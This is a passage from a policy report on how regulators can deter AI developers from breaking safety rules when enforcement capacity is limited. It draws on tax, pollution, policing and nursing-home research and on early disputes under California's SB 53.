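Developers also have to believe the announcement. Suppose A suspects that the regulator will ignore its own list and choose a violator at random. If A gives the list a probability r of holding, and expects all the others to violate, its expected loss is

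3 × [r + (1 − r)/5]

This exceeds the gain of 1 if r is above one-sixth. Even less confidence is enough to deter the other developers, because fewer possible violators remain by the time their turn comes. Doubt about whether the regulator will fine anyone weakens deterrence more than doubt about whom it will fine. If A suspects that the regulator will back down and fine nobody, its expected loss is only 3r, so r has to be above one-third.

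A single developer that cannot be deterred may make the whole scheme fail. Suppose E cares so much about leading the race that it would gain 4 from a violation. If E is at the top of the list, it breaks the rule, pays the fine of 3 and uses up the regulator's capacity, so the other four can break the rule without being fined. If E is at the bottom, the other four obey and the regulator is free to fine E. The regulator should therefore put the developers it can deter at the top of the list. This may be hard to defend in public, because it means putting the most reckless company last.

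Developers that try to comply may still fail, for example because an outside evaluator finishes late. E faces a fine only if the four developers above it all succeed. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing, the probability of that is 66 percent and E's expected loss is almost 2, so E still tries to comply. If each has a 30 percent chance of failing, the probability falls to 24 percent and the expected loss to 0.72, so E does not try. Chassang and colleagues find that in a large group, the share of the list that tries to comply equals the share the government can pursue divided by the share that is unable to comply. For example, if the government can pursue 5 percent of the group and 10 percent are unable to comply, the top half of the list tries to comply.

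Finally, the developers must not collude. If all five agree to violate, they gain 5 in total and the regulator fines A 3. The others can each pay A 0.6, which leaves every developer 0.4 better off than if it had obeyed. A would have to trust its rivals to pay, and the agreement itself might be illegal. A stop order would also be harder to share than a fine, since a payment may not make up for A falling behind its rivals. Collusion would be almost impossible to organise across an industry with thousands of companies, but the leading AI developers are few enough that they might manage it.

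### Choosing an order that does not look arbitrary

Alphabetical order would work in theory, but a company at the top of the list would object to facing a fine because of its name. American courts usually let agencies choose their targets, though a developer could claim that the regulator had chosen it for an unlawful reason, such as the developer's political views. If the developer persuaded a court to suspend the list, or persuaded its rivals that a court might, the threat against A would weaken, and so would the threats against the developers lower on the list.

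The regulator could rank developers by the size of their training runs, which at least has some connection with risk. It could instead promise to pursue whoever breaks the rule first, which treats every company alike. Kleiman notes that if nobody wants to be the first violator, nobody will violate. But the regulator has to know who was first, and it may not if developers conceal their violations for months.

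Ranking developers by how likely they are to respond to a threat would deter the most violations. But if the regulator judged this by past behaviour, a company that had always cooperated would move to the top of the list, so companies would have a reason to appear stubborn.

*When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman's report to the US Department of Justice, suggests concentrating enforcement by offence, time and place as well as by offender. For example, an AI regulator could announce that it will focus on companies that fail to report incidents for the next six months. No company could complain of being singled out, but all five might still break the reporting rule, so the regulator would also need a way to choose which to pursue.

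### A test on taxpayers in Lima

The best direct evidence on priority orders comes from property tax collection in Peru. For *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (2024), Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang worked with Jesús María, a fairly wealthy district of Lima, between April and September 2021. The district could send thousands of legal warnings a month but seize money from only about 400 bank accounts.

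The experiment covered 13,432 taxpayers who had missed a payment. The district treated a randomly chosen half as usual, warning most of them at about the same time and seizing money from some of them months later. It ranked the other half by how much they owed and how likely they were to pay. The top 400 received a letter with a date for seizure, on average six weeks away. The next 400 had 12 weeks and learned that they could move into the top group at any time. The rest received no date. Whenever someone in the top group paid, the next person on the list moved up.

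After five months, the district had collected 9.2 percent more from the ranked half. A few large payments could have distorted this figure, and the increase was 7.5 percent by an estimate less sensitive to them. The district seized money from almost the same number of people in both halves (533 and 531), but it sent the ranked half about a third as many legal warnings. It carried out more than 97 percent of the threats in those warnings, compared with 31 percent in the other half.

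People showed little sign of the chain of reasoning on which the theory depends. Being in the top group clearly made people more likely to pay, but the second group responded little, even though its members knew they might be next. People in the lowest group were slightly less likely to pay than similar people in the other half, perhaps because they learned from the letter that they were a low priority. In a laboratory version of the experiment, Chassang and colleagues found that enforcement in priority order collected more than random enforcement only if players received regular updates on their position as others paid.

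An AI regulator should therefore not rely on developer E working out what A, B, C and D will do. It could set A a deadline, announce when A has complied, and then turn to B. Five companies with good lawyers would probably follow the reasoning more easily than thousands of taxpayers would, but publishing each step would take little effort.

The results also depended on giving people enough time to pay. The district seized the money an average of 19 days later than promised. When Kapon and colleagues simulated the same scheme with a strict six-week deadline and about the same number of seizures, the increase in revenue fell to 1.8 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Short deadlines use up enforcement capacity on people who would have paid a little later. Similarly, a one-month deadline could tie up a regulator with a developer that needs three months to arrange an audit.

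Unlike a regulator of AI training runs, the district knew exactly who owed what and could still collect unpaid tax later. An AI developer at the bottom of the list might finish an unsafe run before the regulator had dealt with the others, and a fine would not undo any harm.

### Focused deterrence against violent groups

Police forces have used a similar strategy against gangs. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire in the 1990s, officials met gang members and told them that if anyone in a gang killed someone, the police would pursue the whole gang for every offence they could prove, including drug dealing and breaches of probation. Kapon and colleagues describe the programme as a form of priority order, because the police dealt with killings in the order they happened, which discouraged gangs from striking first.

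Criminologists call this approach focused deterrence. According to the systematic review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, it is meant to work by making punishment more certain, swift or severe, and also by advertising the enforcement strategy and delivering the threat directly to the people it targets.

In a 2018 review of 24 evaluations, Anthony Braga, David Weisburd and Brandon Turchan found that focused deterrence was associated with a moderate reduction in crime. The effect was smaller in the better-designed studies, and none of the studies was a randomised trial. Many of the programmes also offered jobs or social services and involved local residents, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction came from the threats.

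The evidence mainly concerns violent groups and drug markets, and a software company has little in common with a street gang. But the two situations share some features that matter for this strategy: a small number of known groups commit most of the serious violations, officials can speak to each group, and each group can see what happens to the others. Kleiman also cited the HOPE probation programme as proof that concentrated threats can work, but the larger trial described in the previous section did not reproduce the programme's main benefits.

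### Stricter scrutiny after a violation

A regulator can also concentrate its inspections on companies that have already broken the rules. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why American companies mostly obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, the regulator moves a company from an ordinary list to a watch list if it catches the company breaking the rules. Companies on the watch list are inspected more often and can return to the ordinary list only after an inspection finds that they are obeying the rules.

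Suppose a violation gains a developer 1 unit a year, the fine is 3 units, and the regulator each year inspects 5 percent of the companies on the ordinary list and 25 percent of those on the watch list. A developer that violates while on the watch list faces an expected fine of 0.75 units a year, less than the 1 unit it gains. But it obeys, because doing so may return it to the ordinary list, where it can violate with little risk. If it values next year's profits at 90 percent of this year's, continuing to violate on the watch list is worth 2.5 units over time, while obeying until it can leave is worth about 5.2.

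This developer would spend about one year in six on the watch list and would obey only then. The regulator would inspect it about 8 percent of the time on average. If the regulator spread those inspections evenly, the expected fine would be 0.25 a year and the developer would never obey. The watch list thus produces some compliance with the same number of inspections, but a regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe gains little from a developer that obeys one year in six.

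A watch list deters more if being on it is expensive, for instance because the company has to pay to host resident inspectors. In the example, a developer that would face 8 units of extra costs after being caught would expect a violation to cost it 5 percent of 11 units, or 0.55. With a 10 percent chance of inspection, the expected cost would be 1.1, enough to make the developer obey on the ordinary list too.

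The US Environmental Protection Agency labels some repeat offenders "high priority violators" and subjects them to closer scrutiny and higher fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer estimated that most plants would pay to avoid the label, and that without the escalation, damage from air pollution would be 164 percent higher for the same level of fines. The 164 percent figure comes from a simulation based on plants' past behavior, since the agency never removed the system.

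Power plants and factories operate for decades, so regulators have a long record to work with and companies have a reason to protect it. AI regulators have almost no record yet, and a developer that expects one unsafe run to win the race will care less about scrutiny afterwards. Escalation is more promising for recurring duties, such as quarterly risk summaries, where a missed deadline could lead to closer inspection of more dangerous work.

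### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a regulator can save effort by offering violators who come forward a fine just below what they would expect to pay if they kept quiet. A developer that faces a $600 million fine with a 30 percent chance of detection has an expected penalty of $180 million, so it would rather report the violation and pay $175 million. The offer hardly affects deterrence, because the developer still expects a violation to cost about as much.

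The regulator no longer has to investigate the developers that report, so it can spend more time on the others. If this raises the detection probability to 40 percent, a developer that stays silent will pay $240 million on average, and the regulator can raise the reduced fine for reporting to just below that amount. An early report may also give the regulator time to have a dangerous model tested or secured, which a fine several years later would not.

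The discount has to allow for the other costs of confessing. Suppose news of the violation would cost the developer another $100 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If it stays silent, it has a 30 percent chance of losing $700 million, or $210 million on average, so it will report only if the reduced fine is below $110 million. A discount larger than necessary weakens deterrence, and a full amnesty would let a developer break the rule, keep the gain and then report itself without paying a fine.

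Offering the largest discount to the first violator that reports can also break up collusion. In the five-developer example, each member of the agreement gains 0.4. A developer that reported the others and paid no penalty would keep its whole gain of 1, so each would have a reason to report first. *Ordered Leniency* describes a laboratory experiment with groups of offenders in which discounts for early reporting led participants to report promptly, and calls this a "race-to-the-courthouse" effect. The same offer could apply to a developer, its cloud provider and its contractors if they had hidden a run together. The regulator could make the discount conditional on giving up the gain, so that the first to report doesn't profit.

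### Voluntary commitments in a model of an AI race

The methods above assume that the regulator knows which conduct it wants to deter. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a regulator that cannot tell whether the risk is high enough to justify a penalty. The model uses no data on real developers.

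In the model, developers race in pairs. At each step, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster. In the main example, a developer that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast, and the winner earns a very large prize. If the winner skipped precautions, a disaster may wipe out its gains. Developers tend to copy the strategies of those that earn more, so those strategies spread.

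Without penalties, whether developers take precautions depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is above about 78 percent, developers come to take precautions because skipping them is too dangerous even for the developer that does so. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers would earn more if they all took precautions, but competition leads them not to. Below 33 percent, they earn more as a group if nobody takes precautions, because the faster progress outweighs the risk.

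Penalties in the model slow the violator, much like a temporary stop order. Penalising everyone who skips precautions helps in the middle range but also suppresses fast development in the low range, where it is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues compare this with a system in which pairs of developers can promise each other to take precautions, and a rival or an outside institution penalises only those that break the promise. This system generally leads to less unsafe development in the middle range and leaves developers free to take risks in the low range. If imposing the penalty burdens a rival too much or the penalty hurts the violator too little, some developers promise to take precautions and then skip them.

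The commitments work because most developers that make them take precautions only if their rival has promised to do the same. A developer that refuses to promise gains no lead, since its rival skips precautions too. But this means one refusal can make two developers unsafe, which is a serious weakness if a single unsafe run could cause a catastrophe.

The model also includes only the developers' own gains and losses, which is why a 30 percent chance of disaster counts as acceptable. If a disaster also caused other people harm equal to nine times the value of the prize, then by the model's logic skipping precautions would be worthwhile only below a risk of about 3 percent. If the harm to others were larger still, the freedom to skip precautions would almost never be an advantage, and the case for penalising only broken promises would largely disappear.

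In addition, the outside institution in the model can penalise every broken promise. A regulator that could handle only one case would face the same problem with five broken promises as with five broken laws. California's law resembles the model in fining developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, but it requires large developers to publish a framework.

### Paying private regulators to stay vigilant

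A government could also add enforcement capacity by licensing private companies to supervise developers. Under this proposal, known as a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and each AI company has to hire one of the licensed regulators. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, extend the race model to study how the government should pay these regulators.

Each private regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection tools. The investment costs 1 unit and gives the regulator a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company, which then has to slow down. Without the investment, it catches nobody. The AI companies see this choice before they act, so they can take precautions only if their regulator has invested.

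One option is to pay the regulator a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company it catches. This fails in the model, even though the government pays only for results. A capable regulator deters the companies, so it catches nobody and loses its investment. Regulators learn to stop investing, and the companies go back to skipping precautions.

The alternative is to pay every regulator 1.2 units in advance and take the money back if it fails to catch an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call this "vigilant incentives". A capable regulator that deters its companies now earns 0.2, while an ineffective one earns nothing. Many regulators in the model therefore invest, and unsafe behaviour becomes less common where competition would otherwise encourage it. Some regulators still become complacent after a period of good behaviour, so the improvement is incomplete.

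As in the earlier model, developers learn by copying each other. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that this may poorly describe large companies that plan ahead. They also find that too high a detection rate would deter developers from taking some risks that are worthwhile in the model, although they accept that large harms to outsiders would justify stronger incentives.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that the government always discovers what the private regulators missed. If it discovers only half of these failures, a regulator that invests nothing keeps its payment half the time and earns 0.6 on average, three times as much as a capable one. With a payment of 1.2, the government has to discover at least 83 percent of the failures to make the investment worthwhile for a regulator. A payment of 5 would lower this threshold to 20 percent but cost more than four times as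 much.

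## When firms comply and when they defy

The calculations so far assume that a developer weighs the gain from a violation against the expected penalty. But punishment can also provoke people into offending more, out of anger or pride. Criminologists have mostly studied this reaction in individuals. The best evidence on companies comes from nursing homes and polluting industries, and none of it concerns AI developers.

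### Sherman's theory of defiance

Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, begins by observing that punishment can reduce later offending, increase it or make no difference. In Sherman's Milwaukee experiment, for example, arrest tended to reduce repeat violence among domestic violence suspects who had jobs and increase it among those who did not.

Bouffard explains in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending* that Sherman combined three earlier ideas in defiance theory: John Braithwaite's work on shaming offenders in a way that lets them rejoin the community, Tom Tyler's on fair procedure, and Thomas Scheff and Suzanne Retzinger's on shame and rage in destructive conflicts. Sherman defines defiance as a net increase in offending resulting from "a proud, shameless reaction to the administration of a criminal sanction". Here, defiance also includes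 a company's open refusal to obey a rule before anyone has punished it, which Sherman's definition leaves out.

Sherman's theory has four conditions, all of which must hold. One is that the offender considers the sanction unfair, because it seems excessive or arbitrary or because the official was disrespectful. A developer might feel this way if the regulator fined it for a late report but ignored the same lapse by a rival. This condition depends on the offender's own view, so a fine that a court would uphold can still provoke defiance.

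The offender must also have weak ties to the authority or to the community it represents. A company's ties include its customers, staff and government contracts in a country, and its compliance staff's working relationships with the regulator. A European fine is therefore more likely to provoke defiance in a developer with few European customers than in one that depends on them.

Defiance also requires the offender to feel that the sanction condemns them rather than what they did. A regulator criticises the act when it announces that a developer skipped a required test, but it criticises the company when it calls the developer reckless or untrustworthy. Publicising a fine can deter other firms, but it also makes it easier for an official to slip from criticising the act to criticising the company.

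Finally, the offender must refuse to acknowledge the shame the sanction causes. People who deny that they did wrong may start to take pride in the punishment instead of apologising and changing. A company's executives, for example, might tell staff that the fine is the price of doing important work that officials don't understand.

### Where the theory stops fitting companies

Only the people in a company can feel ashamed of a fine, and a manager who does may not be the one who decides how the company responds. The board can also replace both managers. Lawyers usually handle the dispute, and they have less reason to take the fine personally.

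A company may also defy a regulator because it expects to benefit, for instance by attracting investors and employees who dislike regulation. The deterrence model already covers this case, since the benefit is part of the gain from violation.

A rise in violations after a fine is weak evidence of defiance. The company may have learned that the fine was smaller than it had feared, or that another inspection was unlikely soon, as truck operators apparently concluded after roadside checks. To show defiance, a researcher would need evidence that the company broke more rules because its managers thought the fine was unfair.

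Organisations can express resentment in ways that individuals cannot. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) quotes the director of an American nursing-home trade association, who said that homes would pay a fine they resented by spending less on food or medical supplies, then blame the regulator for the harm to patients. An AI developer that resented a fine could similarly take the money from its safety team, and the regulator could do little about it if no law set a minimum budget for that team.

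### Resisting an authority and dismissing it

Valerie Braithwaite's *Defiance in Taxation and Governance* (2009) distinguishes resisting an authority from dismissing it. People who resist a tax office object to how it uses its power but may accept that it should have that power. People who dismiss it reject the power itself and try to stay out of its reach.

In *Resistant and dismissive defiance towards tax authorities*, Valerie Braithwaite lists five attitudes towards tax authorities, which she calls motivational postures: commitment, capitulation, resistance, disengagement and game playing. These attitudes don't determine behaviour, and someone who resents a tax office may still pay on time. Capitulation means giving in without necessarily agreeing, and game playing means treating the law as something to get around. A developer that designs its training runs to stay just under a compute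 threshold is playing games in this sense, but it is not breaking the law.

A regulator can do more about resistance than about dismissal. Tan and Braithwaite (2018), in *Motivations for Tax Compliance*, studied small businesses in New Zealand and linked resistance to grievances about how the tax authority did its job. They also found that the same taxpayer could cooperate in some circumstances and defy in others. A developer that complains about slow decisions or inconsistent fines might cooperate if the regulator fixed those problems. Better service would do little to persuade a developer that thinks no government should control AI, and the regulator would probably need power over that developer's chips or markets to influence it.

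Some evidence suggests that fair treatment can persuade both groups to comply. *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice* (Murphy, 2016) found that fair treatment could promote compliance, drawing on repeated surveys of tax offenders and a study of people who had recently dealt with the police. The surveys relied on people's own reports of whether they complied.

A threat can cause resentment and still work. Braithwaite and Reinhart (2013) found in *Deterrence, Coping Styles and Defiance* that taxpayers cope with the threat of enforcement by thinking about what is right, feeling oppressed, or taking control of how much tax they pay. They become resistant when feeling oppressed outweighs moral thinking, and dismissive when taking control also outweighs moral thinking. Yet over time, taxpayers who perceived a stronger deterrent evaded less tax.

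### Fair procedure

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), a study of Chicago residents, Tyler argued that people obey mainly because they consider the law and its officials legitimate. They judge legitimacy largely by whether officials listen to them, treat everyone alike and show respect, even when the decision goes against them. In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2025), he accepts that deterrence reduces crime but describes its effects as generally weak. In a study of drug laws that he cites, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5 percent of the differences in behaviour.

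An experiment with drunk drivers in Canberra shows how hard it is to test the effect of fairness. Some drivers went to court, while others attended a conference meant to make them face the harm they had risked and then accept them back. According to *Reintegrative Shaming, Procedural Justice, and Recidivism*, the type of procedure had no direct effect on reoffending. Drivers reoffended less after either procedure if they felt it was fair and had not cast them out. But the experiment randomly assigned only the procedure, so drivers who were already less likely to reoffend may have been readier to see their treatment as fair.

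For a developer, fair procedure would include seeing the evidence, answering it before the decision and being able to appeal to an independent body. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine, and the developer can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice.

### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining persuasion with punishment. They arranged a regulator's options in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base because the regulator should use it most often. The next levels are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up if the company does not cooperate and back down when it does.

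The pyramid is meant for a regulator that doesn't know what kind of company it is dealing with. Some companies break rules by mistake or because they lack the skills to comply, and advice is enough to correct them. Others comply only if they expect to lose money otherwise. Punishing every company from the start could antagonise those willing to cooperate, while relying on advice alone would let the others exploit the regulator. A regulator that starts with persuasion learns from the company's response whether it needs to escalate. Persuasion also works better if the company knows that the regulator can escalate to the harshest penalty.

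Many regulators already work in roughly this way. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, note that officials respond to most violations they detect with warnings, demands for correction and repeat inspections. John Braithwaite (2018) goes further and calls deterrence a weak strategy that regulators can try after somewhat stronger ones have failed. He argues that punishment usually provokes more defiance than deterrence.

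### Objections to starting with persuasion

Critics say companies can delay complying when regulators try persuasion first. Suppose a developer would save $20 million by skipping safety tests and has a 30 percent chance of being caught. If the regulator's first response is always a warning, the developer can skip the tests and run them only if warned. This costs $6 million on average, compared with $20 million for running the tests at the start. To remove the advantage, the regulator would have to fine the developer about $47 million for a first violation, as well as making it run the tests.

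A regulator can reduce this problem by setting short deadlines for correction. It could also offer leniency only to developers that report their own violations, or only for lapses that bring them little gain. But the last option would require the regulator to investigate enough to know which violations were profitable, which would reduce the savings from using persuasion.

The more serious objection is that a first violation by an AI developer may be too dangerous to tolerate. Learning how a company responds to a warning is useful only if the regulator will have another chance to act. Suppose the regulator discovers an unsafe 90-day training run on day 20. The regulator allows 14 days for a reply to a warning and 14 more for a reply to a formal notice, then charges daily fines for 30 days before ordering the developer to stop. The order arrives on day 78, when the run is 87 percent complete.

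John Braithwaite presumes that regulators should start with persuasion, at the base of his enforcement pyramid, but he allows them to start higher when the danger calls for it. An AI regulator could use persuasion for late reports and incomplete documents but immediately stop a run that appears dangerous. It could present the stop as a precaution, hear the developer's case within days and decide later whether to impose a penalty. This might provoke less defiance than an immediate accusation, because the order would concern the run rather than the company's character.

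Firms can also respond to persuasion with paperwork instead of safer practices. In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) use the term "ritualism" for following a rule's procedures while losing sight of its purpose. A developer might publish a long safety framework and hold every required meeting without changing how it trains its models. The regulator would see a cooperative company and have no reason to escalate. It therefore has to check results as well as documents, for instance by repeating some of the developer's safety tests.

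### What the nursing-home studies found

Australian nursing homes provided one of the first tests of whether deterrence works on the people who run organisations. The federal government introduced 31 standards of care in 1987, after scandals over neglected residents. Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed the chief executives of 410 homes between 1988 and 1990. The homes had about 40 employees on average, and three-quarters of the chief executives said they had the final say on most important decisions. Any deterrent effect should have been easier to find there than in a large company, where top managers may not know about a violation.

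The interviewers asked how likely the government was to discover a continuing breach of six standards, how likely each of five sanctions would then be, and how severe. The sanctions ranged from prosecution with a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence. On average, the chief executives put the chance that the federal government would discover the breach at 76 percent, and the chance that it would then cut off all funding at 42 percent. Braithwaite and Makkai thought these estimates were unrealistically high.

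Chief executives who expected more likely or more severe sanctions did not run more compliant nursing homes. Only the perceived chance of detection by state governments, which still had some powers of their own, had a consistent effect, and it was weak (a correlation of about 0.1 with compliance). Braithwaite and Makkai then looked at groups that might be easier to deter, including owner-managers, for-profit homes and people with little belief in the standards, but found no stronger effects. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) followed up in *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* with data collected over time, and again found only partial support for the idea that certainty of detection deters.

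The study may have missed a real effect, because some chief executives called their estimates wild guesses, and errors in such estimates make any link with compliance look weaker than it is. The study also lacked a good measure of what a home gained from a violation. The homes depended on government money and were not racing competitors, so the results cannot show how a developer would weigh a fine against a lead worth billions.

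The inspectors' attitudes seemed to matter more. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* compares inspection teams that disapproved of violations but tried to bring the home back into good standing, teams that stigmatised violators, and teams that were simply tolerant. Compliance improved after visits by the reintegrative teams, fell by about as much after visits by the stigmatising teams, and was in between for the tolerant teams. The reintegrative approach worked only where the home and the inspectors depended on each other. These results fit Sherman's conditions about stigma and weak ties. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), John Braithwaite also found that compliance improved more in homes that felt trusted, although inspectors may have trusted homes that were already likely to improve.

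For *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, Makkai and Braithwaite used second inspections of 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months after the first. They asked the chief executives still in their posts whether inspectors were consistent, unbiased and respectful of their rights, whether mistakes were easy to correct, and whether they had influenced the process. The combined measure of fairness did not predict which homes improved, but one component did. Homes improved more if the chief executive felt that the inspectors had taken their views into account. Praise from inspectors also predicted improvement, while expected sanctions did not.

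The chief executives who felt fairly treated were much more satisfied with the regulator (a correlation of 0.54), but not clearly more compliant. However, more than 80 percent of the executives agreed that the inspectors had shown no bias, so the study had few cases of serious unfairness to examine. Inspectors might also have given better ratings to executives who argued their case well. Makkai and Braithwaite accept this as a strong rival explanation, though they note that independent inspectors gave a sample of homes nearly the same scores.

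All of these papers draw on the same group of homes, so they are not independent confirmations. They also cannot show whether larger fines would have worked. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Patrick Schumacher on the Role Of Civil Monetary Penalties* discusses research on American nursing homes suggesting that fines below half a percent of annual patient revenue may be too small to deter. Very large fines, however, may damage a home's finances. California's maximum AI fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that has to pay it.

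### What firms learn from penalties on others

Thornton and colleagues examined whether companies notice when a regulator punishes another firm. They chose eight serious environmental cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in 2000, with penalties of up to $9 million or more than three years in prison. They telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and states. About 70 percent of the facilities had fewer than 100 employees.

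Only 42 percent of the people interviewed recognised the case from their own industry, but 89 percent could remember a fine on some other company. When the interviewers described the case and asked them to estimate the fine, 68 percent of those who gave a figure were too low by about a factor of ten.

Even so, 63 percent of respondents said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most had reviewed their compliance programmes, and about a third had installed new equipment. Respondents were more likely to have acted if they could describe particular cases, but not if they thought detection and a fine were more likely. This doesn't fit easily with the usual account of deterrence, in which news of a penalty changes behaviour by raising the perceived risk.

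Thornton and colleagues suggest that most of these companies already intended to comply. News of a penalty reminded them to check whether they were complying, and reassured them that competitors who cheated would not get away with it. The researchers cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. He thought 20 percent of people would obey any regulation, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would go along as long as the government caught and punished the 5 percent.

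AI developers may especially need reassurance that rivals who break the rules will be punished, because there are so few leading developers. If one of five evades the rules, it could soon be ahead of the other four, which may be willing to comply but not if it means falling behind. By punishing the evader, the regulator keeps them from having to choose between complying and keeping up, even if none of them fears being punished itself.

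The survey offers little evidence about new regulation, as Thornton and colleagues acknowledge. When they conducted it, the American government had been seriously enforcing environmental law for more than 25 years, so companies already assumed that violations had consequences. AI developers have no comparable experience, and may not believe that a regulator will impose a penalty until they see it do so.

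### Why the studies disagree

Studies of actual enforcement generally find stronger effects than studies of what managers believe. Shimshack and Ward's research on paper mills, described earlier, found that a fine on one mill sharply reduced violations at others. In *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, Gray and Scholz examined injuries and safety inspections at 6,842 American manufacturing plants between 1979 and 1985. They estimated that a 10 percent increase in inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2 percent. Both the general likelihood of inspection and a plant's own inspections had an effect.

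Two explanations can reconcile these results with the studies of managers' beliefs. If a fine mainly prompts a manager to check the equipment, violations will fall without any change in the manager's estimate of the risk. Gray and Scholz rejected the idea that plants simply calculate expected penalties, partly because the probability of a penalty and its size had different effects. Errors in managers' guesses would also weaken the apparent link between beliefs and compliance, but they would not affect studies based on enforcement records.

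The studies also disagree about how much the size of a fine matters. Size made little difference in the nursing homes and only a small difference at the paper mills. But in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, environmental managers responded as strongly to a larger fine as to a more likely one. That study asked managers to choose between hypothetical scenarios that stated the size and likelihood of the fine. The survey by Thornton and colleagues found that managers often don't know either figure in practice. Large AI developers employ lawyers who know the maximum fine, so these companies may respond to its size more like the managers in the hypothetical scenarios.

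Schell-Busey and colleagues found in their systematic review that combinations of measures deterred corporate crime more consistently than single measures. They relate this success to John Braithwaite's approach. The finding lends some support to the pyramid, but it does not show that a regulator should begin with persuasion.

The quality of this evidence is also disputed. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which assesses research reviews, has low confidence in the Schell-Busey review but high confidence in a 2014 review by mostly the same researchers. In a reply, *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), John Braithwaite welcomed the number of useful studies the researchers had found but pointed out that the studies had limits for most of the tests.

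### Conditions for compliance without defiance

The research suggests six conditions under which a penalty is more likely to lead to compliance than to defiance. "Well supported" means several independent studies of companies agree. "Weakly supported" means the evidence comes from only one or two such studies, or mainly from individuals, and "inferred" means the condition rests on reasoning. Even the well-supported findings come from industries other than AI.

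- A clear duty: weakly supported. Thornton and colleagues cite a survey in which environmental lawyers blamed violations mainly on the number, complexity and frequent changes of the rules, far more than on the cost of compliance. These were opinions, and the lawyers' clients had an interest in simpler rules.
- Feasible compliance: inferred. A developer cannot obtain an independent audit if there are no qualified auditors, and would have good reason to consider a fine for failing to do so unfair. None of the company studies tested this directly.
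- A credible and proportionate sanction: well supported as to credibility, because fines and inspections with penalties reduced violations or accidents in paper mills and factories. Proportionality is only weakly supported. When Thornton and colleagues told people the actual penalty in their industry's case, 85 percent thought it reasonable, but the survey did not test how companies react to penalties they consider excessive.
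- Equal treatment of rivals: weakly supported. The survey responses suggest that companies want competitors who cheat to be punished. In the nursing homes, however, managers' views of whether inspectors were consistent did not predict compliance.
- A fair hearing: weakly supported. Managers who felt that inspectors had listened to them ran homes that improved more, but the overall measure of fairness had no significant effect. The stronger evidence comes from taxpayers and other individuals.
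- A way back to good standing: weakly supported. Compliance rose after visits by inspectors who wanted to bring homes back into good standing. Makkai and Braithwaite also quote a New Jersey inspector who said that homes rarely appealed against a ban on new residents, because the regulator lifted it as soon as they had fixed the problem. An AI regulator could similarly end a stop order once the developer had completed the missing tests, provided the tests showed that the run was safe to continue.

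## How AI developers have responded so far

California gained the power to fine large AI developers in January 2026, and the European Commission did in August. By mid-November 2026, no developer was known to have paid a fine under either law. The record consists mostly of accusations, denials, lawsuits and lobbying, so it provides more evidence of how developers argue with regulators than of how they react to punishment.

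Most of the disputes involve OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The Midas Project is a nonprofit that monitors AI companies.

| Dispute | Legal basis | What the accuser wants | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project against OpenAI, February and September 2026 | SB 53 | A finding that OpenAI broke the law, though only the attorney general can seek a fine | OpenAI denies any breach |
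| California against OpenAI, 16 November 2026 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Court orders, OpenAI's profits from the conduct, $2,500 per violation | No ruling |
| Florida against OpenAI, 1 June 2026 | Consumer protection, negligence, public nuisance and other claims | Among other things, no new models without outside approval | Request undecided in late September |
| xAI against California, 29 December 2025 | US Constitution | An end to a law on disclosing training data | On appeal |
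| xAI against Colorado, 9 April 2026 | US Constitution | No enforcement of the state's AI Act | Enforcement on hold in June |

### Two accusations under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first launch it was treating as "High capability" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

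Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. It argued that OpenAI had promised in its framework to add extra safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developer's wishes once the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, and had released this one without them. OpenAI denied this. It called the wording ambiguous and said it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

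The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised, which under SB 53 can determine whether there was a violation. OpenAI had put the model in the High category as a precaution. If doing so can trigger duties that carry a fine, a developer that is unsure about a model has a reason to choose the lower category.

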